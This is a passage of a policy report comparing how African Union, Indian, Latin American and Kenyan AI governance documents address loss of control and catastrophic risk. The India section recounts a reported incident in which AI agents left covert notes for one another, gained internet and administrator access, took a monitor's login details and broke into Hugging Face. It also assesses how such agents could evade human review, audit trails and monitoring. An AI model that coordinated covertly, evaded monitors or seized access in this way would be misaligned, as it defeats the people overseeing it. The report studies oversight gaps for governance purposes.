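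By this timetable, the advisory board and the centres should exist by the end of 2026. The advisory board, which is separate from the ethics board, would support the Union and its member states with research, technical help and training for policymakers. It would not review new AI systems. The strategy sets no specific dates for the ethics board, the expert group or the annual conference. It says only that all its measures should begin in the first phase, so the Union could start planning these three in 2026 and still be on schedule.

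Funding is also uncertain. The draft gave the cost as "ZZZ million", a placeholder, and referred to an appendix with targets, a schedule and costs for each action. The adopted text gives no figure. The Commission was asked to write a five-year implementation plan and to find the funds, partly from member states, companies and development partners. An expert group can meet online at little expense, but a centre of excellence has to pay salaries and an annual conference needs a budget each year.

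The planned monitoring would reveal little about whether anyone had worked on catastrophic risk. The Union intends to build an AI readiness index that tracks each country's progress on the priorities in its own national strategy, so a country that left catastrophic risk out of its strategy would not score lower for doing nothing about it. The Continental AI Strategy also mentions an "African AI risk profile" among the tasks for which the Union needs more staff and skills. That profile could correct the omission in section 1.4.2, but the Strategy gives no outline or deadline for it.

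The African Union Development Agency (AUDA-NEPAD), which carries out the Union's development programmes, published an AI roadmap for 2025 to 2030 in February 2025. A panel of experts on emerging technologies guided the work. The agency presents the roadmap as a companion that turns the strategy's policies into practical steps. Its emphasis is economic, with plans for AI education, computing power, digital trade and an investment fund. For governance, the agency proposes certification standards for AI, a dashboard to track each country's progress, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test new products under supervision.

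AUDA-NEPAD also proposes an AI Governance Advisory Council to give expert guidance on "AI ethics, risk mitigation, and regulatory alignment". Governments would have to decide how this council relates to the strategy's advisory board and ethics board, since the three could easily duplicate one another's work. "Risk mitigation" is broad enough to cover loss of control, but a council could also meet that remit by working only on bias and privacy.

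The first stage of AUDA-NEPAD's roadmap, in which governments set up their AI governance structures, runs until 2027, a year after the strategy's first phase ends. A government could therefore miss the strategy's deadline for setting up a body and still meet the roadmap's.

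## Loss of control in India's AI Governance Guidelines

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* address loss of control more directly than the African Union did. They list it as one of six categories of risk, discuss it in a three-paragraph subsection and recommend safeguards. These safeguards suit an AI system that a bank or an electricity company already uses. They would do less about a system that hides what it is doing, or one that causes problems while its developer is still training it. The American developer OpenAI had incidents of both kinds in 2026. By late November of that year, the Indian government was preparing an AI law, which the guidelines' drafting committee had considered unnecessary.

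### Loss of control among the six categories

The six categories are malicious uses, bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks, loss of control and national security. The entry on loss of control is the shortest, at a single line with no example. The committee writes that loss of control "could disrupt public order and safety", which could describe a one-day failure of a city's traffic lights as well as a worldwide disaster. The committee doesn't mention mass deaths or irreversible harm, so it names loss of control but does not present it as a catastrophic risk.

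The committee's ten-point overview on page 9 has a shorter list of risks, which includes the other five categories but not loss of control. The committee's case against a separate AI law comes directly after this list. An annexure supports that case by matching seven harms, such as deepfake impersonation and discriminatory hiring, with the Indian laws that apply to them. Loss of control is not among the seven. The committee may have been right that most AI risks don't need a separate law, but it gave no example of an existing law that would deal with loss of control.

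The subsection explains the risk in one sentence, saying that AI systems can evolve in ways that are hard to predict fully. That could describe both a chatbot that gives odd answers and a system that resists shutdown. India's AI Governance Guidelines note in their introduction that some experts expect AI to outperform people at scientific research and creative work within a decade, and ask what this would mean for governance.

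The government's Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, raised the same subject at the launch. According to Hindustan Times' *Govt committee lays down guidelines for AI governance in India*, he mentioned claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, was only two years away, and said India should work out how to prepare. He also doubted that developers could reach it just by adding more chips. The committee's guidelines do not use the term AGI or include a plan for it.

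The committee wrote at least part of the subsection after the ministry published its consultation draft in January 2025. An endnote to the opening sentence cites a report on emergency preparedness for loss-of-control incidents, which the American research organisation RAND published on 30 July 2025. The citation doesn't show whether the January draft discussed loss of control. The committee knew of work on emergency planning, since it cited the report, but the Guidelines contain no emergency plan for an AI system that has escaped its operators' control.

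### Human review, circuit breakers and records

The committee's main safeguard is human review at critical decision points, where people should be able to check an AI system's output, override it or add their own judgement before it causes harm. For example, if a system at an electricity company proposed cutting power to a district, an engineer would have to approve the cut. The committee connects this to "People First", one of its seven guiding principles, under which humans should have final control over AI systems "as far as possible". It recommends human review only "where appropriate" and does not define a critical decision point.

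Human review is useless where a system works faster than people can follow. The committee gives the example of high-speed algorithmic trading, and for such cases it suggests circuit breakers, automated checks or limits on the whole system. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading automatically when prices move too far. Prices are easy to measure, but there is no equivalent single measure for an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) that writes software or manages a computer network. The agent's operator would have to decide what counts as abnormal, such as a sudden rise in network traffic or a request for new permissions.

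For critical sectors in particular, the committee adds regular monitoring and testing, procedures for reporting problems, and audit trails, which are records of what a system did and when.

The committee condenses these ideas into one recommendation: "Require human oversight and other safeguards to mitigate loss of control risks". It adds that this matters especially in sensitive sectors with critical infrastructure. None of the chapter's other five recommendations begins with "Require". The Press Information Bureau's summary, also titled *India AI Governance Guidelines*, uses "mandating" instead. Because the guidelines are voluntary, neither word creates a duty until somebody with legal powers issues a rule.

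The committee doesn't say who that should be. It generally expects regulators to make rules for their own sectors, so the central bank could require circuit breakers in banking. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology has overall responsibility for both regulating AI and promoting its adoption. The action plan has no item on loss of control. On the four questions, the Guidelines therefore name the risk, explain it briefly and attach a measure, but they assign responsibility for it only through the general expectation that regulators cover their own sectors.

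### The warning about "covert protocols"

The committee gives its most specific warning about loss of control in a passage on foresight, two pages before the list of categories. It says that advanced AI systems may communicate and coordinate without people, and may create "covert protocols" or work together in ways that worsen security problems, spread disinformation and cause "disruptive loss of control".

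A covert protocol is a way of exchanging messages that people do not notice or cannot read. For example, two AI agents that negotiate deliveries for different companies might start signalling prices to each other through the order of items in a list, without anyone telling them to. Each message would look normal to a manager.

In response, the committee recommends clear monitoring standards, audit trails and human review at critical decision points. These help if the agents communicate openly, but if they hide their signals, a reviewer could read every message in the audit trail without seeing anything wrong. Developers might do better to limit which agents can contact each other, or to pay researchers to look for hidden signals, but the committee proposes neither. It promises more detail in the subsection on loss of control, but does not return to coordination between AI systems there.

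The Guidelines also treat loss of control as a future problem. They suggest foresight research and simulation exercises as India's AI industry matures, and their action plan lists scenario planning as a long-term step. Agents at OpenAI were exchanging unauthorised messages within nine months of the Guidelines' release.

### Two hard cases

Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the drafting committee, later described an incident at OpenAI in a newspaper article with Jayat Joshi, *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (2026). By their account, copies of an unreleased model, trained to collaborate, faced an impossible problem during a training run and found that they could leave notes for one another on an internal server. The copies gained internet access within two weeks and administrator access within six. Staff noticed only when the agents crashed the server.

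The second phase took place during an evaluation with nearly 900 security puzzles. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts much of the world's open AI research. Days later, agents obtained administrator access to one of the developer's research clusters and the login details for the security tool meant to monitor it.

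These events suggest testing the committee's measures against both an agent that evades its monitor after a company deploys it and one that acts during training, before any company or regulator can inspect it.

| Measure | Agent that evades its monitor at work | Agent that acts during training |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Fails if the agent acts without submitting a decision | Helps only if the developer requires approval for steps such as internet access |
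| Circuit breakers and system limits | Can work if the agent cannot change them | Can work if the developer builds them into the training environment |
| Monitoring and testing | Monitoring fails; earlier testing might reveal the behaviour | Depends on the developer |
| Audit trails | Help investigators afterwards if the agent cannot edit them | Same |
| Reporting | Starts only when somebody notices | Same, and the proposed system is voluntary |

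Circuit breakers are the most useful measure in both cases, because they can work without anyone understanding what the agent is doing. For example, disconnecting a training cluster whenever it contacts an outside address doesn't require reading the agents' messages. The committee suggests such limits for situations in which people are too slow, but doesn't discuss those in which the agent deceives people or takes over their tools.

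In the training case, it is also unclear who would follow the advice. The committee's industry guidelines are voluntary and apply to anyone "developing or deploying AI systems in India", so they would cover a laboratory in Bengaluru but not one in San Francisco. According to the glossary, humans should be involved in training too, but the stated purpose is better performance and reliability.

The committee wants a national database of AI incidents, with confidential reports and no threat of penalties. But the guidelines define an incident in two ways, so the Bengaluru laboratory might not know whether to report an escape that it stopped in time. The main text uses an OECD definition, which requires an incident to lead to a specific harm. The glossary also includes unpredictable behaviour that could cause harm. An agent that reached the internet during training but did no damage would count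 only under the glossary's definition. Reports of such near misses may be the most valuable, since they warn other developers before anyone gets hurt.

The committee also recommends regulatory sandboxes, which come closer to the training stage. Companies could develop new technology in restricted environments and receive some legal immunity. In return, they would publish what they tested, the safeguards they used and the risks they observed. A government could use these disclosures to learn how agents behave before release, although companies would choose whether to take part.

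### Innovation first, and applications before technology

Under another of the seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", responsible innovation should take priority over cautious restraint, "all other things being equal". Read literally, the principle applies only when other things are equal. They are not equal if a safeguard would prevent serious harm, so a regulator could impose that safeguard without going against the principle.

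In practice, much depends on what evidence a regulator needs before it can say that other things are not equal. The committee wants a risk framework for India based on empirical evidence of harm. That is sensible for deepfakes, of which India has many examples, but a rare disaster leaves no such evidence until it happens. The committee also advises regulators to give priority to "real and present harm or a threat to life, livelihood or well-being". A regulator could cite the word "threat" to justify acting against a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, but it would have to argue the case. The committee advises against mandatory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary".

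A second choice has a larger effect on loss of control. The committee's general approach is to govern AI applications through sector regulators rather than regulate the underlying technology. This addresses deployment risk, which comes from how and where institutions use a system, but does little about model risk, which comes from what the system can do. A telecommunications regulator knows which network controls are dangerous to automate, but no sector regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model still in training.

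The choice made sense for a country that mostly uses models from abroad, but India also helps pay for training its own. When the committee wrote the guidelines, the government was supporting four startups to build Indian foundation models (large, general-purpose models) and covering up to a quarter of their computing costs. The government could make safeguards during training a condition of this funding without passing a law, but the committee did not suggest this.

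The committee prefers voluntary measures, arguing that they can change quickly as risks develop and can provide evidence for binding rules later. Sood's office made a similar argument in a January 2026 white paper. According to *Govt should consider national database for AI incidents* (Aryan, 2026), voluntary steps such as security reviews and attempts to make systems misbehave would let companies practise before the steps became compulsory. This gradual approach works if the early incidents are small enough to learn from.

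### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

The committee wants the IndiaAI Safety Institute to be the main body guiding the safe development and use of AI in India. It recommends a hub-and-spoke model, in which a central office coordinates work at partner institutions. It does not list the partners, but the guidelines' glossary mentions universities, companies, startups and government.

The institute's proposed tasks include testing AI systems for risks, drafting standards and evaluation methods, advising regulators and companies, training officials, and representing India in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It would also analyse emerging risks, which could include loss of control, but its more detailed tasks concern other subjects. Its forecasting research would cover online safety, privacy, data governance, jobs and competition, and the tools it promotes would deal with bias, fairness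 and explaining AI decisions.

The committee gives the institute no power to demand access to a model, so the institute would need the developer's permission to test an unreleased frontier model for dangerous behaviour. The hub-and-spoke design could make permission harder to get, since a developer might hesitate to share such a model with several universities. The design is better suited to work on Indian languages and local forms of discrimination, which benefits from expertise at many institutions.

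Accounts of the institute's status conflict. S. Krishnan of the IT ministry wrote in his 2025 foreword to the Guidelines that the government had already set it up. A year later, a fellow of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, reviewed the Guidelines' progress in Mint's *AI governance* and found that efforts to make the institute operational were still under way. In the same month, officials told the broadcaster NDTV that an AI safety institute was "being considered" (*AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*). They may have meant a larger or legally separate body, but NDTV does not clarify this.

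The review in Mint mentions no tests of frontier models by the institute. According to the review, the government's wider AI programme has supported 13 research projects on bias, explainability and deepfake detection. These projects are useful but would not show whether a model would deceive its monitor or try to copy itself elsewhere.

### The Governance and Economic Group

The government created the committee's two proposed coordinating bodies in April 2026, with some changes. The committee had suggested an AI Governance Group chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser. The government instead set up a ten-member AI Governance and Economic Group led by the IT minister, with the adviser as a member. The newspaper Business Standard identifies nine of the ten posts, including the chief economic adviser and the head of the government think tank NITI Aayog. The home and foreign ministries and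 the sector regulators, which the committee had wanted in the group, are not among the nine.

The extra word in the group's name reflects an added role. Officials expected the group to direct most AI funding towards a few uses, probably in health care, agriculture and education, that could show measurable results within 12 to 18 months. They also expected it to coordinate a response to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had proved able to break into older software. One official told Business Standard that other companies would match Mythos within two to three years.

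A separate Technology and Policy Expert Committee advises the group on new AI capabilities, risks and gaps in regulation. The IT ministry's secretary heads it, and its members include Ravindran, representatives of three industry bodies and the director of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar. The drafting committee had also proposed including experts in national security.

By June 2026, the group was working on an AI risk framework and a proposed AI law, unnamed officials told Business Standard. The framework would set rules for how frontier developers deal with Indian users. It would also give the central government emergency powers to order a company to stop a particular AI tool or service.

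An emergency power of this kind would partly fill a gap in the Guidelines, which had no procedure for stopping a dangerous system. It would work best against a service with a known operator and customers in India. If agents had already copied themselves to other computers, ordering their developer to stop the service would not remove the copies. The power would also do little about a training run abroad, because the planned rules apply to a developer's dealings with Indian users.

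### Ravindran's case for independent checks

After the events at OpenAI, commentators argued over whether the agents had "gone rogue" or had only done what their training rewarded. Ravindran and Joshi find both views too narrow and ask why such powerful agents were running in an environment that could not contain them. Part of their answer is that investors have put large sums into frontier AI on the promise of AGI. Another part is that developers have to switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can really do, and in this case no monitoring remained to catch what the agents did next. By their account, the developer understood the full situation only after about two months and Hugging Face's own disclosure.

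The article calls for independent checks on AI systems, tiered access rules, mandatory incident reporting, and experts working full-time to "independently measure, monitor and inspect". Mandatory reporting goes beyond the voluntary reports that Ravindran's committee had recommended ten months earlier. He still considers the Guidelines thoughtfully drafted, so the demand is better understood as an addition to them than as a retraction.

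In the events he describes, independent inspectors might have noticed the new internet access during the training run, weeks before the server crashed. They could also have kept watching during the evaluation after the developer switched off the model's own safeguards. But they would need the right to enter the laboratory, which Indian inspectors do not have in the United States. India could require inspection results as a condition of selling a model to Indian customers, or it could rely on inspectors in the developer's country.

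Others in the industry disagreed about how far binding rules should go. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured argued for an independent regulator that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order repairs and delay the release of an unsafe model. Chetan Mangalwedhe, the founder of TalentiFi-X, wanted binding rules only where organisations use AI for decisions in areas such as hiring, lending or public services. He said that India mostly deploys other countries' models and that a general AI law could burden its startups. He would reconsider if an Indian laboratory trained a model at frontier scale or if a system in use caused systemic harm.

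Mangalwedhe's position is close to the committee's original approach, but binding rules that start only after serious harm would come too late to prevent the first disaster. Padmanabhuni's regulator could act earlier, but its power to delay a release would not prevent a model from escaping during training unless it could also inspect the training run. The government maintained that it saw no reason to slow India's AI work, which it said focused on applications and models suited to people's needs.

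### From guidelines towards a law

In October 2026, the government changed its position on legislation. On 8 October, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced that a consultation paper would appear within a month and form the basis of a "techno-legal" framework (Hindustan Times, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*, 2026). "Techno-legal" is the government's term for building legal requirements into software design. On 23 October, Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now justified a law (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026).

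Officials still wanted to leave much of the detail to sector regulators. One told Hindustan Times that rules could be tighter in critical sectors, but that strict rules from the IT ministry would affect everyone (*As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*). For example, the telecommunications regulator's draft guidelines of 30 October would have telecom companies assess AI systems before use, provide human oversight and report serious failures, as Barik describes in *Why India wants telecom operators to report critical AI cybersecurity incidents*. Internal safety committees could recommend shutting down a faulty system, and companies would remain accountable for AI they bought from others.

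The draft turns several of the drafting committee's ideas on control into specific tasks for named companies, but it would cover only the telecommunications industry. In 2023, the same regulator recommended an independent AI regulator, but the government never acted on the proposal, according to Hindustan Times' *Telecom regulatory body wants companies to report serious AI failures*.

The danger had also become less remote. According to Barik, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, reported that autonomous AI agents had gained unauthorised access to Indian companies' systems. In November, CERT-In published AI auditing guidelines that bind only the auditors it has approved, according to Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI*.

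Reports in November differed on what the national law would contain. NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* cited unnamed sources who said the government was considering separate safety requirements for the most powerful models and might introduce a bill in parliament's Budget Session, early in 2027. Such requirements would clearly depart from the Guidelines, because they would depend on what a model can do and not only on how people use it. Officials gave NDTV a more cautious account, in which the government would use existing laws where possible and add liability rules and testing standards. They said the consultation paper was still going through internal checks and that ministries, then the public, would comment before drafting of the law began.

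The public consultation had not started by 25 November. Krishnan said that day that the papers were "in the final stages" and would come out shortly, according to Asianet Newsable's *MeitY Secretary Confirms Government AI Regulation Papers Coming Soon*. Even the stricter version reported in the press, which includes tests before launch, would not cover training. A developer's agents could escape during training, and the finished model could still pass every test.

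## Ethics as the frame of the Latin American ministerial declarations

Ministers from Latin America and the Caribbean adopted four declarations on AI between 2023 and 2026, three of them at summits on "the ethics of artificial intelligence". The declarations deal mainly with human rights, jobs, privacy and inequality. They contain nothing comparable to the African Union's clause on existential risk or India's recommendation on loss of control.

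### From Santiago to Santo Domingo

Twenty countries signed the first declaration in Santiago, Chile, in October 2023. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023) lists them, including governments as different as those of Chile, Cuba, El Salvador and Venezuela. The ministers set up a working group to prepare an intergovernmental AI council for the region, and chose Chile to lead it. They write in the *Declaración de Santiago* that some uses of AI put human rights at risk and cause fear and uncertainty about work, privacy, democracy and new inequalities. They also warn of discrimination and gender bias.

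The ministers come closest to discussing catastrophic risk in the preamble. Paragraph 10 says that "muchos escenarios son aún impensados" (many scenarios are still unimagined), and they call it an unavoidable duty to analyse possible scenarios with scientists and inform the public. Unimagined scenarios could include anything from a catastrophe to a new kind of job. In the operative text, the ministers want their review of possible new laws to consider *ex ante* regulation, which applies before any harm occurs. This is the right kind of regulation for irreversible harm, but they don't mention such harm or give an example of a danger that needs regulating in advance.

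Colombia hosted the next meeting, in Cartagena in August 2024. The OECD's entry, *Cartagena de Indias Declaration for Governance* (2026), notes that the result belongs to the same regional process but was not a formal UNESCO summit declaration. The text lists 17 countries, while Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Cartagena de Indias Declaration for Governance* counts 16, apparently because it leaves out Cuba, which had entered a reservation to one paragraph.

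The ministers in Cartagena promised to exchange knowledge about AI development, education and governance, and to coordinate their positions at international meetings. They named fewer risks than in Santiago, mainly bias and discrimination. Paragraphs 1 to 5.14 of the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* do not contain the word *riesgo* (risk). They contain *seguro* or *segura* (safe or secure) five times, always in a list of adjectives such as "ética, segura y responsable".

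At Cartagena, the ministers also mentioned general-purpose and advanced models, the category that includes frontier AI, as something they wanted to build. In paragraph 5.5 they promised to exchange good practices for developing such models in Spanish and Portuguese, and Colombia's technology ministry, MinTIC, had listed Spanish-language models among the aims of the summit. The paragraph does not include a promise to exchange good practices for testing the models.

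In Montevideo in October 2024, the ministers approved a roadmap, made the working group a permanent forum and put Uruguay in charge of it. They no longer mentioned the intergovernmental council. They agreed to meet every year, but the next summit took place 20 months later. The declaration mentions risks only in general terms.

Delegations from more than 20 countries attended that next summit, in Santo Domingo in June 2026. EIN Presswire's *Caribbean Voices Shape the Future of Ethical AI at Regional Summit* names Anguilla, Aruba and Curaçao among the delegations, so the total may include non-sovereign territories. The ministers approved a second roadmap and made the working group responsible for monitoring it. The Dominican Republic took over the group's presidency for 2026–2027, according to DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026).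 The OECD's summary of the declaration lists disinformation, unequal access to technology and AI's environmental impact as the challenges.

For catastrophic risk, the answer to all four questions is no in every declaration, although the answers for Santo Domingo are based on published summaries. The ministers did better on some other risks. For each meeting, the table applies the last three questions to one risk that the ministers did name.

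| Meeting | Risk | Explained? | Measure? | Body responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santiago | Harm to workers | Yes, as unemployment and exclusion, especially of young people | Monitoring, and protection if justified | None named |
| Cartagena | Bias and discrimination | No | None aimed at it | None named |
| Montevideo, with roadmap | Environmental damage | Yes, including the electricity used to train large models | A regional study | Working group |
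| Santo Domingo, with roadmap | Disinformation | Not in the OECD's summary | A response playbook | A new group of specialists |

The Montevideo row has a yes or a concrete entry in every column. The ministers could therefore explain a risk, order work on it and put a body in charge within a process about ethics.

### Where the Montevideo roadmap could have covered frontier AI

The Montevideo roadmap, *Hoja de Ruta de Inteligencia Artificial Ética* (2024), has five priority areas and 11 "products" that the working group was meant to deliver within about 12 months. None of the products concerns catastrophic risk, but several could have included it within the existing priority areas.

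| Priority area | Products | A frontier-risk measure that would have fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and regulation | A survey of the region's AI rules; a method for drafting and supervising new ones; a subgroup on disinformation | A chapter of the method on general-purpose models; a second subgroup on serious AI incidents |
| Talent and the future of work | A framework for AI literacy; workshops for government leaders | A workshop on responding to an emergency caused by a foreign model |
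| Protection of vulnerable groups | A guide to gender in digital policy; a study of racism and discrimination in public security | A study of who would suffer most if AI failures cut off essential services |
| Environment, sustainability and climate change | A guide to AI in disaster resilience and conservation; a study of AI's environmental risks | A section of the guide on AI as a cause of disasters |
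| Infrastructure | A study of demand for high-performance computing; recommendations on data for training algorithms | Safety tests as a condition for using shared computers |

The drafting method was the best opportunity to address dangerous models, because UNESCO and CAF offered to help any country apply it, and one chapter on the subject could have influenced several national laws. The chapter might have included guidance for legislators on how to define the most capable models, what test results to demand from a developer, and which authority could suspend a service. Governments that host no frontier developer could still use such rules to decide which models to allow into their hospitals and power grids.

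The working group considered advanced AI when it wrote the roadmap. It mentions large language models, the systems behind chatbots, once for the electricity they consume and once as a reason the region needs more computing power. It also writes that generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, poses challenges that need a quick and flexible response. It lists challenges concerning democracy, human rights, privacy, digital security, intellectual property and disinformation.

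The working group explains the risk to jobs more fully than most other risks, citing an OECD estimate that automation could replace more than 25% of jobs in the region, against an average of 14% in OECD countries. The roadmap gives no similar estimate for an engineered pandemic or a long power cut, even though either could do more damage in a country with weak hospitals or an old grid.

### The 2026–2027 roadmap

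The second roadmap keeps the five priority areas and a 12-month schedule. According to the OECD, it moves from planning to implementation. Besides the work on disinformation, its products include an online course on gender and AI, a regional standard for data infrastructure, and studies and workshops on infrastructure and data sandboxes (controlled settings for testing uses of data).

Neither the OECD's summary nor SciDev.Net's report on the summit mentions frontier systems, autonomous agents or loss of control. Both are much shorter than the documents they describe, so they could have left out a minor clause on these subjects. But the OECD probably would have listed a product devoted to any of them, because it lists products as specific as the gender course.

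Brazil and Chile had already nominated members to the panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers loss of control, but the summit had different priorities. Participating states agreed that one of the region's greatest challenges was to strengthen people's ability to understand and use AI responsibly, according to EIN Presswire's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap*, a repost of a UNESCO statement.

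The outside experts whom SciDev.Net interviewed for *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* did not ask for the inclusion of frontier risk either. Federico Lecumberry, who teaches machine learning at Uruguay's University of the Republic, regretted that the word "sovereignty" was missing, though the ministers had said in Montevideo that they wanted the roadmap to strengthen the region's "digital sovereignty". Luciana Benotti of the National University of Córdoba in Argentina called for regional coordination to address the exploitation of workers. She also worried that schools and newsrooms could adopt AI tools that make people think alike and erase the region's historical memory.

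### How subjects get onto the agenda

National officials known as focal points propose and rank the products, and ministers approve the list at a summit. According to the *Hoja de Ruta de Inteligencia Artificial Ética*, the selection also depends on feasibility, timing and the availability of technical assistance. The approved version is dated 2 October 2024, the day before the Montevideo summit opened, so officials had already worked out the list before the ministers received it.

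The assistance comes mostly from UNESCO and CAF. They gave technical and financial support to the Santiago meeting, where the ministers agreed to consider asking them to support the working group for two years. By Montevideo they had offered to continue as the group's technical secretariat and to help pay for the roadmap. One stated purpose of the roadmap is to set priorities for their assistance. A proposal was therefore more likely to succeed if UNESCO, an education and culture agency, or CAF, a development bank, could help carry it out. Nine of the 11 products in the first roadmap are mainly documents, such as studies, guides and recommendations, and the other two are the workshops and the disinformation subgroup. Testing whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons would require specialists, secure facilities and the developer's cooperation.

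UNESCO also supplies the main diagnostic tool, its Readiness Assessment Methodology. In the *Declaración de Montevideo*, the ministers describe it as a way to measure countries' progress in implementing UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics, and they express interest in assessing every country in the region. At Cartagena they had also mentioned a similar tool from the United Nations Development Programme. A government that relies on such an assessment will tend to work on the weaknesses it reveals. If the questionnaire has no question about who would respond to a dangerous model, the assessment will not show that a country has nobody assigned to do so.

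Like the ministerial declarations, the largest civil society consultation around the Santo Domingo summit focused on ethics rather than frontier or catastrophic risk. Globethics (2026) collected the views of 30 civil society and academic organisations through a survey, a webinar and a meeting held the day before the summit. Its position paper is about human rights, sustainable development and the differing capacities of regions.

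The need for agreement also limits what ministers can write. In Montevideo, they spoke of reaching consensus and stressed each country's power to set its own policy. Even mild texts can lose support. In November 2026, ministers from the Ibero-American community, which also includes Spain and Portugal, launched an alliance to promote responsible, safe and people-centred AI. Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026) reports that Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from the agreement.

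The need for consensus cannot fully explain the omission, though. The African Union's members differ at least as much, and its Executive Council still adopted a clause on existential risk. Governments can easily accept such a clause when it only commits them to debate. Disagreement would explain the lack of a strict rule on frontier models better than the lack of any mention.

### Two readings of the silence

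The ministers may take catastrophic risk seriously but consider it outside the purpose of an ethics summit and a matter for defence ministries, cybersecurity agencies or international meetings on AI safety. A clause limiting the declarations to ethical questions, or referring catastrophic risk to another forum, would be strong evidence for this reading. So would statements on the subject by the same governments elsewhere.

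The summit titles and the repeated references to UNESCO's Recommendation partly support this reading, but the ministers did not interpret "ethics" narrowly. Their first roadmap covers supercomputers, disaster resilience and data for training algorithms, which are not obvious subjects for an ethics meeting. Preventing mass death is at least as much an ethical matter as these, and the principles the ministers endorsed in Santiago include *inocuidad*, or doing no harm. They named even fewer risks at Cartagena, where the summit title put governance and AI development first.

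The ministers also did not refer catastrophic AI risk to another body. They mention other regional processes, such as ECLAC's digital agenda (eLAC), to coordinate with them and avoid duplicating work. In December 2026, 24 countries approved a new edition of that agenda in São Paulo. La Estrella de Panamá's *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (2026) describes the agenda's aim as helping the region produce technology and not only consume it. That description gives no sign that the agenda had taken up catastrophic risk.

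The other reading is that general phrases already cover catastrophic risk. The strongest support for it is the Montevideo ministers' reference to "current and potential risks and adverse impacts" at every stage of an AI system's life. Those stages include training, which India's application-based approach mostly leaves out. The Santiago declaration's passage about unimagined scenarios also supports this reading.

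The English version of the *Declaration of Montevideo* attaches "current and potential" directly to "risks", which makes the phrase look more deliberate than it is in the original. In Spanish, the ministers wrote "oportunidades, riesgos e impactos adversos actuales y potenciales", where the two adjectives come last and could describe all three nouns or only the adverse impacts. A reader of the Spanish might take the phrase as a reminder that AI has good and bad effects, now and later.

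Better evidence for this reading would be an example of a severe harm next to the phrase, a definition that includes such a harm, or a later product that applies the phrase to frontier AI. The ministers approved the roadmap on the same occasion to put their priorities into practice, so such a product would appear there, but all 11 of its products concern other subjects. The phrase therefore allows the working group to take up loss of control, and the group can propose revisions to the roadmap, but no clause requires it to address the subject.

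The first reading fits the texts better, provided that "purpose" means the agenda that the officials and their supporting organisations built up, not the word "ethics". But the approved roadmap lists only the products that the countries selected, not any they rejected. If the working group's records showed that a government had proposed a product on frontier AI and the others had turned it down, the omission would be deliberate. If nobody had proposed one, the subjects that officials, UNESCO and CAF were already working on would better explain the omission.

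## Safety and risk in the Kenyan, Nigerian, Rwandan and South African strategies

The African Union's 2024 strategy calls for member states to write their own AI policies. Rwanda already had one, Kenya and Nigeria published strategies in 2025, and South Africa published a draft policy in April 2026 and withdrew it 16 days later. The four documents are mostly about growth, skills and fair treatment. Kenya's planned task force on AI-related cyber threats comes closest to a measure against catastrophic risk.

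### Kenya's strategy

The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (March 2025) is mainly an economic plan. The government wants three AI-capable data centres and a national chip factory within five years, and hopes to export AI products to the rest of Africa. It prioritises small models that can run on cheap devices, so it is not planning to build frontier AI.

A section called "Key AI Concerns in Kenya" has eight headings:

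- lost jobs
- unequal access to technology
- data sovereignty and privacy
- ethics and human rights
- weak regulation
- local competitiveness
- public services
- the environment

The government presents these as its citizens' concerns, and its consultations mostly support this. People at town hall meetings worried about jobs, inequality, misinformation, privacy and the effect of AI on critical thinking. Online survey respondents from 17 counties mentioned ethics, privacy and security. Consultations like these are good for finding harms that people have already experienced or can easily picture, but they are unlikely to identify dangerous abilities in models that haven't been released.

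Kenya's strategy uses the words "loss of control" in a passage on data sovereignty. It warns of a "potential loss of control over critical AI data" because foreign companies hold so much of Kenya's data in foreign data centres. The risks it describes are privacy breaches, outside manipulation and threats to national security. Neither existential risk nor AI systems escaping human control appears among the eight concerns or in the table of challenges, which covers jobs, foreign regulation, competition, cybersecurity and disinformation.

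In Kenya's strategy, "safety" usually appears beside words such as "security" and "ethics". The most specific use is in the governance theme, where the government promises "AI risk and safety frameworks" so that Kenya develops trustworthy systems that "operate securely and ethically". These frameworks could include a test for dangerous behaviour, but the sentence refers to systems that Kenya develops. Covering a foreign model used by a Nairobi bank would require a broader rule.

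Some experts interviewed for Kenya's AI strategy wanted the country to "define AI safety in the context of the Global South". The strategy reports this request, but its table of 12 key terms, which includes "neural networks" and "edge computing", does not define AI safety.

The strategy is more specific about misuse. Its introduction lists automated cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and unauthorised surveillance, and a later passage adds phishing, hacking and deepfakes. Neither passage mentions biological or chemical weapons. Two projects address the cyber threats. One is a task force, drawn from several kinds of organisation, within a proposed National Cybersecurity Operation Centre. The other is a set of systems to detect and respond to "AI-specific" threats in critical sectors.

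On the four questions, the strategy partly names large-scale misuse, explains it briefly, attaches a measure and plans a responsible body. But the government had not yet set up the centre that would house the task force, and "AI-specific threats" could mean attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, or both. The government would also judge success partly by a 100% pass rate on cybersecurity audits, but an organisation can pass an audit of known weaknesses without being ready for a new kind of attack.

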